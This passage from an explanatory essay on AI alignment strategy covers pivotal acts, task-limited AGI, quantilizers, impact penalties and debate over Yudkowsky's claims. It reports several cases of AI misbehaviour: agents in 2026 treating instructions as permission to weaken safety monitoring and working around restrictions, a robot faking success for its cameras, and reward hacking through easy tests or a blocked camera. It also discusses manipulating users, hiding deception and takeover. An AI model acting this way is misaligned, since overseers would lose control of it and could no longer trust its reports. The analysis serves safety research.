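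Ngo argued that an AI adviser that understood the situation better than people do might find options they have missed. Before physicists knew how to build nuclear weapons, nobody could have written a good plan for controlling them. Once people understood that a bomb needs enriched uranium, they could design much more effective controls. Similarly, limiting computing power became an obvious option for AI only after it was clear how much modern systems depend on it.

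Forecasting is the easiest part of this to test, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. Mowshowitz reports that when somebody asked Claude how likely a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was within a 40-day window, Claude put the chance at 0.05% and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Claude later said its biggest mistake was not considering that somebody might be asking because the proof already existed.

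Human forecasters also did badly. Just before the announcement, the forecast on the site Metaculus was for a proof around 2035, and Williams reports that Tao had recently speculated about 2050. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, had put a 10% chance on anyone solving another Millennium problem by the end of the year. The Millennium problems are seven famous problems that include the Riemann hypothesis. One missed forecast is weak evidence about an AI's general accuracy, and the questions weren't identical. But this forecast was about AI progress, the subject on which a safety adviser would most need to be right, and the AI was overconfident in the same direction as the humans.

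Yudkowsky's objection would apply even to perfect forecasts. An adviser leaves people to act, and Yudkowsky knows of no act by which people could end the danger. He also doubts that a lack of good ideas holds people back. In his conversation with Ngo, he said that countries could already be twice as rich if they made it legal to build houses and hire people. Many economists have given that advice, and governments have mostly not taken it.

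This objection is strongest against an AI that tells people things they already know. It is weaker if the obstacle is a specific problem that nobody has solved, such as how to verify that a rival isn't secretly training a dangerous model. A government that refused a treaty it couldn't verify might sign one it could. In the same conversation, the AI researcher Carl Shulman said that the Soviet Union and others ignored the ban on biological weapons, which had no provisions for verification, while the nuclear and chemical treaties, which had them, worked. But he explained the difference by saying that the major powers didn't care much about biological weapons, so even a perfect inspection scheme designed by an AI would help only if governments wanted to use it.

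The remaining option is to have the AI change their minds. Yudkowsky ranks superhuman persuasion among the most dangerous things to ask of an AI, because the same skill would work on its operators. A safer version would rely on demonstrations that anyone can examine, leaving people to draw their own conclusions. The Riemann proof was such a demonstration, and Yudkowsky says people had named it in advance more often than any other result as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He thought it meant an extinction-level threat could be close, while Williams thought it might show only that AI is good at abstract problems. If informed observers disagree this much about a warning sign that people had agreed on beforehand, a demonstration would have to be much more frightening to make every major government stop, and an AI capable of arranging one might already be too dangerous to run.

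## Designing an AI that can do the chosen task and little else

Once developers have chosen a task, they can work out which abilities the AI needs and try to leave out or restrict the rest. How much they can leave out depends heavily on the task.

| Task | What the AI could do without | What safety would then rest on |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems that people have chosen | Knowledge of people and of the physical world | The sealed box and the proof checker |
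| Building a brain scanner from nanosystems | Detailed models of human minds | Small side effects and a reliable way to stop the machines |
| Doing alignment research | Control of physical equipment | People's ability to check the research |

Each of these systems would be a task AGI, which follows bounded orders instead of pursuing long-term goals as a Sovereign would. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a task AGI a genie.

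Arbital gives four reasons why a task AGI might be easier to make safe than a Sovereign. It can ask its users what they meant, both before it starts and while it works. It needs only enough power for the job, whereas a Sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Its tasks end after a limited amount of effort. Finally, its developers only have to describe a safe way of doing one thing. Explaining "cure cancer" so that the AI doesn't kill patients is hard, but probably easier than explaining everything that people value.

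Asking helps only if the AI notices that an order is ambiguous, and a task ends only if the developers have specified it so that more effort stops paying off. Arbital describes the overall gain from these advantages as a step down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". Yudkowsky advises thinking about Sovereigns first, because researchers are then more likely to list all the problems before deciding which ones a limited design avoids.

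The standard exercise in Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* is to design an AI that people can safely ask to paint all the cars on Earth pink. The AI mustn't paint everything pink to make sure it paints every car, or run over people who stand in the way. If it builds nanomachines to do the painting, they have to stop replicating afterwards. An abort button would have to switch off the nanomachines too, since stopping only the AI would leave them running.

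### Making the work come to an end

Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible within a bounded part of space, in limited time and with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is not a task because another paperclip is always better. In Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, the enchanted broomstick keeps adding water to a cauldron until the workshop floods, even though filling one cauldron sounds like a proper task.

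Capping the reward doesn't solve this. Suppose an AI scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so painting a second car adds nothing to its score. The AI can never be certain that it has succeeded, so it prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success to one with a 0.999 chance, and it might use enormous resources to raise that chance slightly.

Developers could instead let the AI accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success, a rule known as satisficing. This permits modest plans but doesn't rule out extreme ones. Arbital's *Mild optimization* notes that the AI could also meet the threshold by building a second AI that maximises, or by becoming a maximiser itself. Developers want mild optimization, in which the AI does the job well enough, then stops, and doesn't hand the job to something that tries harder.

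### Sampling from actions that people trust

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a form of mild optimization with a mathematical guarantee. Her quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people already trust, such as those a human would likely take. It ranks these actions by their predicted success at achieving the goal, keeps the best fraction $q$, and picks one of those at random. With $q = 1$ it imitates the human, and as $q$ approaches zero it behaves more like a maximiser.

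Let $\gamma(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under the trusted distribution, and let $c(a) \ge 0$ be a cost that the developers forgot to include in the goal. The quantilizer picks each action it has kept with probability $\gamma(a)/q$ and never picks the others. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before, so the expected cost satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c]}{q}.$$

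Suppose there are a million equally likely ways for a human to do a job, and exactly one of them causes a catastrophe. Under this trusted distribution, the human has a one in a million chance of causing it. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ chooses at random among the 10,000 highest-scoring ways. In the worst case the catastrophic way is among them, and the quantilizer has a one in 10,000 chance of picking it, a hundred times the human's. A maximiser would pick the catastrophic way every time if it had the highest score.

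Taylor also showed that no other rule can do better at the stated goal under the same limit on harm. The guarantee holds even if no one knows what the harm is, which makes it unusually useful for developers who worry about what they have overlooked.

According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer may also avoid a satisficer's tendency to delegate to a maximiser, because building a maximiser would be very unusual under the trusted distribution. This argument is weaker now that engineers set AI agents to work every day, since a distribution copied from their behaviour would make delegation ordinary. Developers would have to remove it from the distribution on purpose.

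The guarantee is also much weaker when the AI makes a series of decisions. If a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ chooses each step separately, it can make a particular step up to 100 times as likely, so a disastrous three-step sequence can become up to $100^3$, or a million, times as likely. A sequence that humans would follow once in a million attempts could then be certain, and the guarantee would not limit its probability at all. Developers can avoid this by having the AI quantilize once over whole plans, but then they need a trusted distribution of such plans.

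For a pivotal act, such a distribution may not exist. Suppose that people acting as usual would complete the task with probability $g$ and cause a catastrophe with probability $c$. To succeed almost every time, the quantilizer has to discard nearly all the failures, so $q$ can't be much larger than $g$. The limit on the chance of catastrophe is then about

$$\frac{c}{g}.$$

To keep this below 1%, people would have to succeed at least 100 times as often as they caused a catastrophe. That is plausible for painting a car. But Yudkowsky turned to AGI because he knew of no act by which people could end the danger themselves, so $g$ is tiny. If $g$ is one in a billion and $c$ is one in a million, the formula gives a limit of 1,000, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1.

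Breaking the work into steps that people can do would raise $g$ for each step, but the risk from quantilizing would then multiply across the steps. A related worry on Arbital concerns a quantilizer that measures outcomes against what would happen if the AI did nothing. If a good long-run future is very unlikely by default, this quantilizer would tend to choose policies that fall short of it. The method therefore suits an AI that does familiar work somewhat better than people do, but most candidate pivotal acts are unfamiliar work.

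### Keeping side effects small

A mild optimizer might still find an easy plan with terrible side effects. Developers could try to list the effects it must avoid, but the list would depend on human values in complicated ways and would probably leave something out. Arbital's *Low impact* explores the hope that "big change" has a much simpler definition than "bad change". An AI that avoided all unnecessary big changes would also avoid the bad ones.

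Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, looked for a definition of low impact that would keep a powerful AI from changing the world much even if somebody gave it a dangerous goal. Taylor et al. (2016) listed the same problem among the open questions for machine learning, asking which objectives would discourage a system from having too large an impact.

One simple approach subtracts a penalty from the AI's score. Let $U(\pi)$ be how well plan $\pi$ achieves the goal, $o_\pi$ its outcome, and $o_0$ the outcome if the AI does nothing. The AI then chooses the plan that maximises

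$$U(\pi) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[d(o_\pi, o_0)\big],$$

where $d$ measures how different two outcomes are and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

In a made-up example, ordinary paint gives a 0.99 chance of a pink car and changes the world by 2 units, while self-replicating nanomachines give a 0.9999 chance and change it by 1,000. With no penalty, the AI chooses the nanomachines. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the paint scores 0.988 and the nanomachines score slightly below zero, so the AI uses paint. With $\lambda = 1$, the paint scores −1.01, so the AI does nothing, which scores 0.

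Choosing $d$ is the difficult part, because an AI that searches hard for a low penalty will exploit any flaw in $d$. Arbital describes an AI that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the death rate where it would have been. Another AI might edit its programmers' minds so that they behave as though it had never acted. The weather causes the opposite problem. If any movement eventually rearranges the atmosphere, the AI incurs the maximum penalty as soon as it moves, and deliberately causing a hurricane adds no further penalty.

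Limiting an AI's impact is harder when its task is a pivotal act, because the act is meant to have an enormous effect. If it works, no later AI destroys the world, and a simple impact penalty would count that as a vast change. The AI might then carry out the act in a way that was likely to fail. Developers could exempt whatever follows from success, but if the task were to paint a car pink, that would also exempt nanomachines in the paint that kept replicating after the car was pink. If developers exempted only the good consequences, they would have to define "good", which limiting impact was supposed to make unnecessary.

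Arbital's fallback is to use the measure to decide what people should check. The AI would report the largest expected effects of its plan, and its operators would approve the ones they wanted. An imperfect measure could still be useful for this if it never missed a large effect and the operators understood what they were approving.

### Staying close to the examples and asking about the rest

Developers also have to tell the AI what counts as success. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* gives a small example. Someone says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category, and that 4, 14 and 28 don't. "All odd numbers" fits, but it also includes −1 and numbers with hundreds of digits. "All prime numbers between 3 and 19" is slightly more complicated but includes far fewer unchecked numbers.

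The same approach could keep an AI from making a poisonous burrito. If the AI has never seen a poisoned burrito labelled as bad, the simplest rule that fits its examples won't exclude poison. Developers could add an example containing botulinum toxin, but the AI might still not learn to avoid ricin or radioactive iodine. A conservative AI would make something very similar to the good burritos it had seen, which contained none of these poisons.

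Its examples also have to be about the burritos themselves, not just pictures of them. A commenter on Arbital passed on a real case from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn, whose team trained a robot to put a block into a slot and to recognise success. The robot learned to hold the block where it looked to the cameras as if it was in the slot, though it was far away. The commenter thought the team fixed the problem by also giving the robot the position of its joints.

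Conservatism can also apply to plans, so that an AI asked for a burrito would buy ingredients and cook them instead of assembling one with nanomachines. This makes a strange and dangerous plan less likely even if the impact measure has a loophole. But a team that wants a brain scanner nobody has built can't limit the AI to familiar methods. Arbital suggests that the AI could mark each unusual step and show it to the user, though for a new technology that could be nearly every important step.

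An AI that asked the user about everything would be safe but very slow, so the AI needs to recognise which questions are worth asking. Suppose all its training photographs of camouflaged tanks were taken on sunny days and all its photographs of empty forest on cloudy ones. The AI should notice that "tank" and "sunny" both fit the examples and ask which one the user meant.

Asking also gives the AI a reason to influence the answers. Yudkowsky argues in *User manipulation* that an AI which follows instructions will expect to succeed more often when its users give it easier ones, unless its developers prevent this. It could then gain by steering users towards easy requests. A low-impact AI would similarly gain if its operators approved more side effects. Such steering would be harder for an AI that lacked detailed knowledge of people, which is one of the main advantages of excluding whole subjects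 from an AI's knowledge.

### Leaving out whole subjects

*Epistemic exclusion* is about how to build an AI that is very good at predicting the rest of the world but neither knows nor wants to know what is in your basement. This is hard because other facts depend on what is in the basement, such as the electricity bill, the sound of a pump and the smell on the stairs. To predict these accurately, the AI might build something that functions as a model of the basement without technically being one.

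Keeping an AI from modelling human minds would be harder than keeping it from modelling a basement, because human minds affect far more of the world. Developers would need to detect every time the AI modelled a person or anything that people even partly affect, which includes prices, traffic, the contents of a laboratory cupboard and most other things on the Earth's surface. The scheme would be easier to apply to an AI that worked only on simulated molecules.

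Another option described on Arbital is an AI that uses algorithms its developers know, doesn't modify itself, and needs approval from human monitors before it thinks about any new subject. This could require many monitors. If the AI requested approval for one new subject every second and each decision took a minute, 60 people would have to be on duty at all times. Today's language models don't fit this design, since their developers wrote the training code but don't know most of the algorithms the models learned.

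An AI might also have to lift the exclusion to do its job. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* considers an AI whose developers stop it from thinking about distant superintelligences, in case reasoning about them lets those minds influence it. If the AI later needs a defence against that influence, it will have to design one without any of the developers' work to guide it. The essay recommends building in the defence from the start, though its author admits to having no idea how. More broadly, it argues that an exclusion may last only until the AI finds a good reason to end it.

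### Attempts to limit real systems

Developers can now test some of these ideas on language models. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried the most direct form of exclusion in *Deep Ignorance*. They removed text about biological threats from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. The models were much worse at questions related to biological weapons and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. Further training on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats didn't fully restore the knowledge. Earlier safeguards, which were added after training, had failed after far less further training.

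This is a success for exclusion, and it works even on models that anyone can download and alter. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search tool, because filtering removed facts but not the general ability to reason with them. Human psychology is also much harder to filter out than a specialised topic, because it is present in nearly every novel, email and forum post, and removing all of those would leave very little text.

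*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) limits how far ahead a system plans. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system gets credit for a step that leads to reward later, which can teach it to set up a trick many steps in advance. *MONA* bases the credit for each step only on its immediate reward and an overseer's judgment of whether the step looks useful. The overseer can consider the future, but what actually happens later doesn't change the credit.

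In one test, a language model wrote tests for a piece of code, then wrote the code, and was rewarded if the code passed. Under ordinary training, it learned to write very easy tests. In another, a simulated robot had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera, and under ordinary training it learned to block the camera and push in more boxes. Training with MONA prevented both behaviors without the researchers having to spot them first.

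With this method, the system learns only strategies whose steps look sensible to the overseer. That limitation is fairly minor when the overseer understands the task. But if a pivotal act depends on steps that no human can evaluate, the overseer will either reject them or approve them without understanding them, and either way the method loses much of its value.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants to design an AI with no goals at all. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One would form theories that explain data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions. Both would keep track of their uncertainty. People could use the system for research, or as a guardrail that estimates the chance of harm from another AI's proposed action and blocks the action if that chance is too high. Bengio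 founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea.

A Scientist AI resembles the oracles that Alice and Bob discussed, but its developers would also train it to have no goals. It could make a task AGI safer by checking the AGI's plans. If it were used on its own, people would have to act on its answers, so it would be enough only if they could end the acute risk period with information alone.

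AI companies have mostly built the opposite, general agents trained to finish long jobs, and in 2026 some of these agents overstepped their limits. In October, OpenAI described cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. The same month, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the effects minimal. OpenAI said its cases might be harmless over-persistence, though it had no satisfying explanation.

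Arbital predicted this pattern under the name "nearest unblocked neighbor". When developers forbid an AI's preferred plan, its next choice may be a very similar plan that the prohibition doesn't cover. The incidents show that an agent can learn to be persistent much more readily than it learns when to give up. Mild optimization may still be possible, since nobody had designed these agents to be mild.

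They also illustrate MIRI's warning, in the discussion under *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, against relying on a system's weakness. A system that searches for unwanted solutions and fails only because something blocks it becomes more dangerous as its abilities improve, even if its goals stay the same. Arbital similarly advises, in the context of mild optimization, that developers try to make every part flawless and not count on the fallbacks.

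### Whether a limited AI can compete

All of these restrictions have drawbacks. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, thinks the drawbacks are too great and that researchers should aim for competitive alignment, which means making aligned AI about as capable and cheap as unaligned AI across all its uses. He wants aligned systems to run factories, write software, help defend countries, enforce agreements and speed up alignment research. People with such systems could then hold their own against a smaller group that used unaligned AI freely.

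In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided. He thinks aligned systems can reduce the danger through many ordinary contributions, none of which has to be decisive. They can advance alignment research, demonstrate the risks convincingly, and take up opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. In his view, looking for one decisive task gives researchers an unrealistic picture of what AI companies should do.

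Christiano had made a more technical objection years earlier, in his exchange with Yudkowsky on Arbital. He argued that a task AGI needs a person for every medium-term or long-term decision. People will soon need help from other AIs to make those decisions, and those AIs will need people too, so the human effort could grow exponentially. He suggested an AI that predicts what its user would say and consults the real user only occasionally. If the original design is safe, he argued, the new one can fail catastrophically only by predicting the user wrongly. He expected most wrong predictions to be harmless, since even a crude model of people would predict that the user doesn't want to die.

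Yudkowsky answered that an accurate prediction can also be fatal. A powerful search might find a fatal plan that the user really would approve, because the plan exploits a mistake in the user's judgment. He also thought it was probably much easier to specify "don't affect things needlessly, and tell me about the large effects" than to predict everything a person would count as harm. He gave better than even odds that a Sovereign would be much harder to build than a cautious task AGI. But he thought it possible that nearly all the difficulty lies in getting an AI to do anything its developers specify, in which case limiting the task would hardly help.

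Rob Bensinger instead replied that competitiveness isn't the main issue. He thought that even if developers could align systems exactly as powerful as the strongest unaligned ones, they would still need to perform a pivotal act at once or die. Having equally powerful systems doesn't protect people if attacking is easier than defending.

Christiano thought this measured time in the wrong way. If AI speeds up everything, a couple of calendar years could contain decades' worth of thinking and negotiation, which aligned systems would use to strengthen defences and enforce treaties. Governments might eventually need much stronger international agreements, but he saw little reason to expect these to come from an AI company taking over the world. Much therefore depends on whether one system can suddenly become far more capable than all the others. Many aligned systems of ordinary strength wouldn't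 help much in that case, but if progress is gradual, Christiano's many small contributions would have time to add up.

A limited AI doesn't need to win customers to perform a pivotal act. It only has to finish one job while the leader is still ahead. If an unrestricted AI would need $t$ months and the restrictions make the work $k$ times as slow, the leader finishes in time when

$$k\,t \le L.$$

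If the developers had a six-month lead and the job would take an unrestricted AI two months, they could accept restrictions that made the AI three times as slow. Meeting this standard is much easier than matching unaligned AI at everything. It would be harder if the world already contained many slightly weaker AIs, because their owners may have taken the resources the plan needs or built defences that also stop the leader. The companies' leads of a few months are also too short for a restriction that makes the work ten times as slow.

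### The temptation to give another order

Because a task AGI keeps taking instructions, its users could misuse it for as long as it runs. Christiano points out that the power to restrict everyone's computers would also let an AI company dictate a new world order. Existing governments would correctly see that as a threat to their existence and might attack first. The users could then persuade themselves that they needed to give the AGI a second instruction for their own protection.

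Even a task that seems modest can leave people with a lot of power. If users asked for the ability to shut down unsafe AI projects for the foreseeable future with as little disruption as possible, someone would have to decide, for years, which projects were unsafe. The researcher Wei Dai has also warned that AI could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up. An AI sincerely trying to help might also offer them options they couldn't resist, or arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive.

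Some of the technical limits would also reduce the risk of misuse by the AI's owners. A system that can only prove theorems gives them no weapon, and an AI that can build only brain scanners is less tempting than one that can build anything. But most of the safeguards protect users from the AI without stopping them from using it to harm others. For example, if the AI asks permission before every large side effect, a user who wants the side effect can say yes.

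Developers could require several people to approve each order, or build the AI to accept a single task and then shut down for good. With the second option, they could not use the AI to correct a mistake or repeat an act whose protection had worn off. MIRI focused mostly on choosing the right people. It wanted everyone in command to understand how dangerous alignment is, and non-technical leaders who would not interfere if the technical leaders decided to delete the code or abort the project. It also wanted them to be committed to the common good and humble enough not to carry out every idea that sounded good. Outsiders would have little way to check for that commitment and humility before the project had its AGI.

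## Judging the claim that no safe and sufficient task exists

If a weak AI could end the period of acute risk, nobody would need to restrict a powerful one. Yudkowsky calls an AI passively safe if it is too weak to do great harm, whatever it is trying to do. A weak pivotal act is a pivotal act that a passively safe AI could perform and that humans could not perform without it. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had ever named a weak pivotal act because "nothing like that exists".

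His standard of safety was low. He said he would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He claims that any AI strong enough for such a task could kill everyone, so people would survive only if its developers had aligned it well enough to meet at least that standard.

### The argument step by step

Yudkowsky spread the argument over several entries in his list. Put in order, it runs as follows.

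1. Soon after the first developer can build AI capable of destroying the world, several others will be able to as well, and one of them will do it unless somebody stops them.
2. Stopping all of them takes great power, because they don't want to stop and are about as capable as the people opposing them.
3. Humans can't do this on their own, or they could do it today.
4. An AI weak enough to be passively safe can do little that humans couldn't do without it.
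5. Therefore no passively safe AI can stop all of them.

Yudkowsky leaves the claim about weak AI mostly implicit. A reader who defended him on LessWrong stated it outright, arguing that if an AI is safe without being aligned, a committed group of humans could do whatever it does.

Yudkowsky also argues against two ways of avoiding this conclusion. He says developers can't give an AI only the useful abilities, because abilities spread to neighbouring tasks, so an AI that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. Nor can they make it reliable through millions of practice runs, because they can't fail a thousand times at a task like burning all GPUs and keep trying. He concludes that developers will have to run an AI that could kill everyone and rely on its design to prevent that. He compares such an AI to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its operators maintain the right conditions.

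One critic answered that neural networks are far more robust than nuclear cores or airliners, which stop working if someone removes a few parts. But being able to keep working when damaged does not make an AI safer if it is working towards the wrong goal.

The main argument is valid. Let $H$ be the set of acts that humans can perform unaided, $A$ the set they can perform with passively safe AI, and $S$ the set of sufficient acts. Then

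$$A \subseteq H \quad\text{and}\quad H \cap S = \varnothing \quad\text{together imply}\quad A \cap S = \varnothing.$$

Anyone who rejects the conclusion must therefore reject a premise. In August 2022, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team rated every point on Yudkowsky's list and published the results as *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. They largely agreed that abilities spread beyond the intended task, but were divided on whether weak systems are insufficient and whether weak pivotal acts are impossible.

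Some of the disagreement was about definitions. One respondent agreed that there are no weak pivotal acts if a pivotal act must prevent any other AGI from ever existing, and another agreed if it must be a single dramatic move. The team thought somebody had to end the acute risk period, but most members rejected the idea that a small group would do it in one unilateral step.

### How much power it takes to stop every rival

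*Is this a Pivotal Weak Act*, a LessWrong post, suggests bacteria that decompose metal, silicon or other materials in GPUs as a counterexample to Yudkowsky's claim. The bacteria would presumably ruin power lines and hospitals too. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky's definition can't include acts that collapse civilisation, because there are several obvious ways to do that without killing everyone.

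The proposal probably isn't weak either, since an AI that could design such an organism could probably design one that attacks people. But it shows that the premise about power needs a qualification. Stopping dangerous AI while leaving the rest of civilisation intact takes much more power than wrecking the industry that AI depends on, which might take fairly little.

*Is this a weak pivotal act* asks the same question about nanobots that destroy only hostile AGIs. It considers whether the act might not count as weak because it is illegal or because hunting for AGIs is too active. A simpler test, given in a reply, is whether the act is safe because it is weak. The nanobots fail that test however selective they are, because only a powerful AI could design them.

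Another defence of the premise is that an AI capable of a pivotal act could probably defeat its own developer, or at least take over the data centre it runs in. A pivotal act has to defeat the plans and defences of every other AI company, and the developer is an AI company too.

The claim is convincing for acts of force but much less so for acts that rivals agree to. Suppose an AI designs a tamper-proof meter that shows inspectors how much computing a data centre has used. The meter could help enforce a treaty, but designing it wouldn't require the ability to overpower the people who install it.

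The power an act needs therefore depends on how many rivals would resist. One DeepMind respondent thought Western AI companies could cooperate, and that this might be enough to end the acute risk period or at least buy time. This is less plausible now than it was in 2022, because Chinese and open-weight models are only months behind. Another respondent expected most of the world to oppose building extremely ambitious AGI, which would leave only a small group to restrain. If that is right, Yudkowsky has overestimated the power required, because governments have plenty of experience restraining small groups.

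### What a weak AI adds to human effort

Taken literally, the claim that weak AI adds little is now false. Claude may not be passively safe in every setting, but nobody has shown that it could kill everyone. Yet Claude and Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for more than 160 years. Volunteers verified the proof in November 2026.

Yudkowsky's defenders can make a narrower claim, that nothing weak AI adds to what people can already do would be enough to stop every rival. That could well be true, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis certainly would not stop any rival. But the narrower claim is almost the same as the conclusion, so it needs separate support, which means examining what weak AI adds and explaining why it is not enough.

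Much of what it adds is speed, low cost and scale. Consider the job of proving that the world's most important software has no security holes of certain kinds. Suppose it would take 500,000 person-years, 20,000 people have the skills, and they have two years. They would finish 40,000 person-years of work, or 8% of the job. If AI did the work of another 230,000 experts, the job would be done in time:

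$$(20{,}000 + 230{,}000) \times 2 = 500{,}000.$$

No copy of the AI would need to be better than a good human expert. Humans could therefore do the job in principle, but far too slowly to help.

However, all the copies together must also be passively safe. One AI with an expert's knowledge of computer security may be harmless, but 230,000 of them could be very dangerous if they shared a goal and worked together. More copies therefore make the AI both more useful and more dangerous. Adding copies helps most when the work requires few of the skills an attacker would use, or when people can reliably keep the copies from coordinating. Securing software requires many of those skills, and it would leave other routes to catastrophe open.

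*Why can't we buy a pivotal event* suggests using a weak AI to make perhaps $10 trillion on the stock market, then spending it to get governments to ban GPUs and destroy the existing ones. It predicts that an intelligence service much smaller than the CIA could locate the hardware. But an AI that could win $10 trillion from other traders, many of whom also use AI, might not be weak. Money also isn't the main obstacle, since the US government already spends about $7 trillion a year and could pay for a campaign against GPUs if it wanted one.

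Mathematics is also relevant to Yudkowsky's point about practice, because developers can train a superhuman ability there and failure does almost no harm. But so far nobody has used such an ability to carry out a sufficient act. One of the DeepMind respondents thought this might be possible if AIs debated each other in front of human judges who could also inspect the models' internal workings.

### Political obstacles behind "humans can't"

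The premise that humans can't solve the problem themselves is largely a claim about politics. Humans have the physical means to stop AI development. If the major governments all wanted to, they could close the large data centres and the few factories that make advanced chips. Yudkowsky himself says people can't solve the problem today because they face opponents who don't want it solved.

An AI might remove a political obstacle without being able to defeat anybody, which weakens the argument that no safe and sufficient task exists. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) suggests that AI could negotiate, find deals that benefit both sides, and help design inspections that reveal cheating without revealing secrets. Carlsmith thinks this kind of help might require less capability than alignment research.

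A sceptical reader of *AGI Ruin* listed reasons why agreement would still be hard: AI is very profitable, many actors are competing to build it, cheating is hard to detect, nobody knows exactly which research is dangerous, and there may not be much time. AI could help most with detecting cheating and working out which research is dangerous. It would do little about the profits or the number of competitors, and might increase both.

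Countries agreed to ban CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, two years after scientists reported the ozone hole. The same reader said the agreement came 13 years after the hole was discovered, but that is the time since chemists first warned of the danger. The case is more encouraging than the reader thought, because governments moved quickly once the damage was plain. It is still an easier case than AI, since few companies made CFCs and they could switch to substitutes.

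Yudkowsky says there is no reason why a weak pivotal act should exist. To see the force of this, let $h$ be the hardest thing humans can manage alone, $a$ the hardest thing they can manage with passively safe AI, and $d$ the difficulty of ending the acute risk period. A weak pivotal act exists only if

$$h < d \le a.$$

If weak AI adds very little, $a$ is barely above $h$, and it would be a remarkable coincidence for the difficulty $d$ to fall between them. No coincidence is needed if AI adds a lot. It would also be less remarkable if politics sets the difficulty, because $d$ then changes over time. For example, after a frightening accident, a treaty might need only a reliable method of inspection.

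People can accept Yudkowsky's argument and still reject his picture of one developer acting alone. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, AI safety researcher Andrew Critch quotes Yudkowsky's passage on weak acts and says he believes it is correct. But he thinks it would be safer for many institutions to bring about the outcome together, partly because of how AI companies and armed forces would react to a single company's plan.

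Yudkowsky replied in the comments under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that such plans sound less frightening mainly because they are vague. He asked what violence countries would face if they refused to let others monitor their computers, and who would control the weapons. Those are fair questions for anyone proposing a worldwide scheme.

### Why gradual progress doesn't settle it

A common complaint about Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* is that it sorts AI systems into weak ones that can't help and strong ones that kill everybody. In *Continuity Assumptions* (2022), Jan Kulveit argues that if AI improves gradually, there will also be systems in between. These might be slightly better than people in some important field but still bad at planning how to kill everyone. By his count, 13 points in *AGI Ruin* depend heavily on a sudden jump in capability, including the ones about weak systems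 and pivotal acts.

Gradual progress would give developers more than one try at alignment. They could test each version of a model for signs of deception, and Kulveit thinks a model wouldn't go from being very bad at deception to killing everyone in a single training step. A reader objected that a model might deliberately hide any progress beyond roughly human level until it was much stronger. Testing each version would catch this only if the model started deceiving developers before it was good at hiding the deception.

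Another commenter explained why continuity alone can't produce a weak pivotal act. Let $c_u$ be the level of capability at which AI becomes useful enough to end the acute risk period, and $c_d$ the level at which an unaligned AI could kill everyone. A weak pivotal act requires

$$c_u < c_d.$$

If progress is smooth, AI passes through every level of capability, but that doesn't determine whether it becomes able to protect people before it becomes able to kill them. If the dangerous level comes first, slow progress might even make matters worse, because people would spend longer living with AI that could kill them but couldn't yet protect them.

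The commenter therefore asked critics to name an act that is "pre-dangerous but also post-useful". Critics only had to offer an example they thought reasonably likely to work, not prove that it would. Everyone could then discuss whether the example was useful enough and safe. This request is reasonable, and answering it would be much more productive than arguing in general about the shape of progress.

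Smooth progress in capability can also abruptly change what an AI is able to do. A slightly better model may have found a way to kill everyone when the previous model had none. A commenter on Kulveit's essay pointed out that this difference matters, however small the improvement. Developers would have tested the new model in a setting where it couldn't kill everyone and would then be using it in one where it could.

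Even if AI becomes useful first, people need enough time to use it. If capability rises by $g$ units a year, the safe and useful period lasts

$$\frac{c_d - c_u}{g}$$

years. With invented levels of 60 for useful and 70 for dangerous, a rise of 20 units a year gives six months. If AI then speeds up its own development so that capability rises by 80 units a year, the period shrinks to about six and a half weeks.

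The same commenter expected that people would waste a two-year period, but said 30 years would be "a different game". Kulveit replied that developers can stop training at roughly human level, and that a small disaster might persuade them to. If so, the length of the period depends on developers' restraint as well as technology, and competition makes restraint difficult.

This disagreement continued after Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book on AI risk in 2025, in which they compared more optimistic researchers to alchemists. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM* responds that the two sides differ mainly in what they expect. Most researchers in the field think future AI will resemble today's systems closely enough for people to do useful safety work now at an acceptable risk.

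### Whether useful systems will be bad at taking over

Ngo's point that evolution did little to optimise human brains for science is also a reason to expect AI to become useful before it becomes dangerous. He asked people to imagine watching evolution and wondering whether the first animals to take over the world would already have solved the Riemann hypothesis. Humans took over without having solved it, but Ngo hoped that AI would be better at science than at taking over the world.

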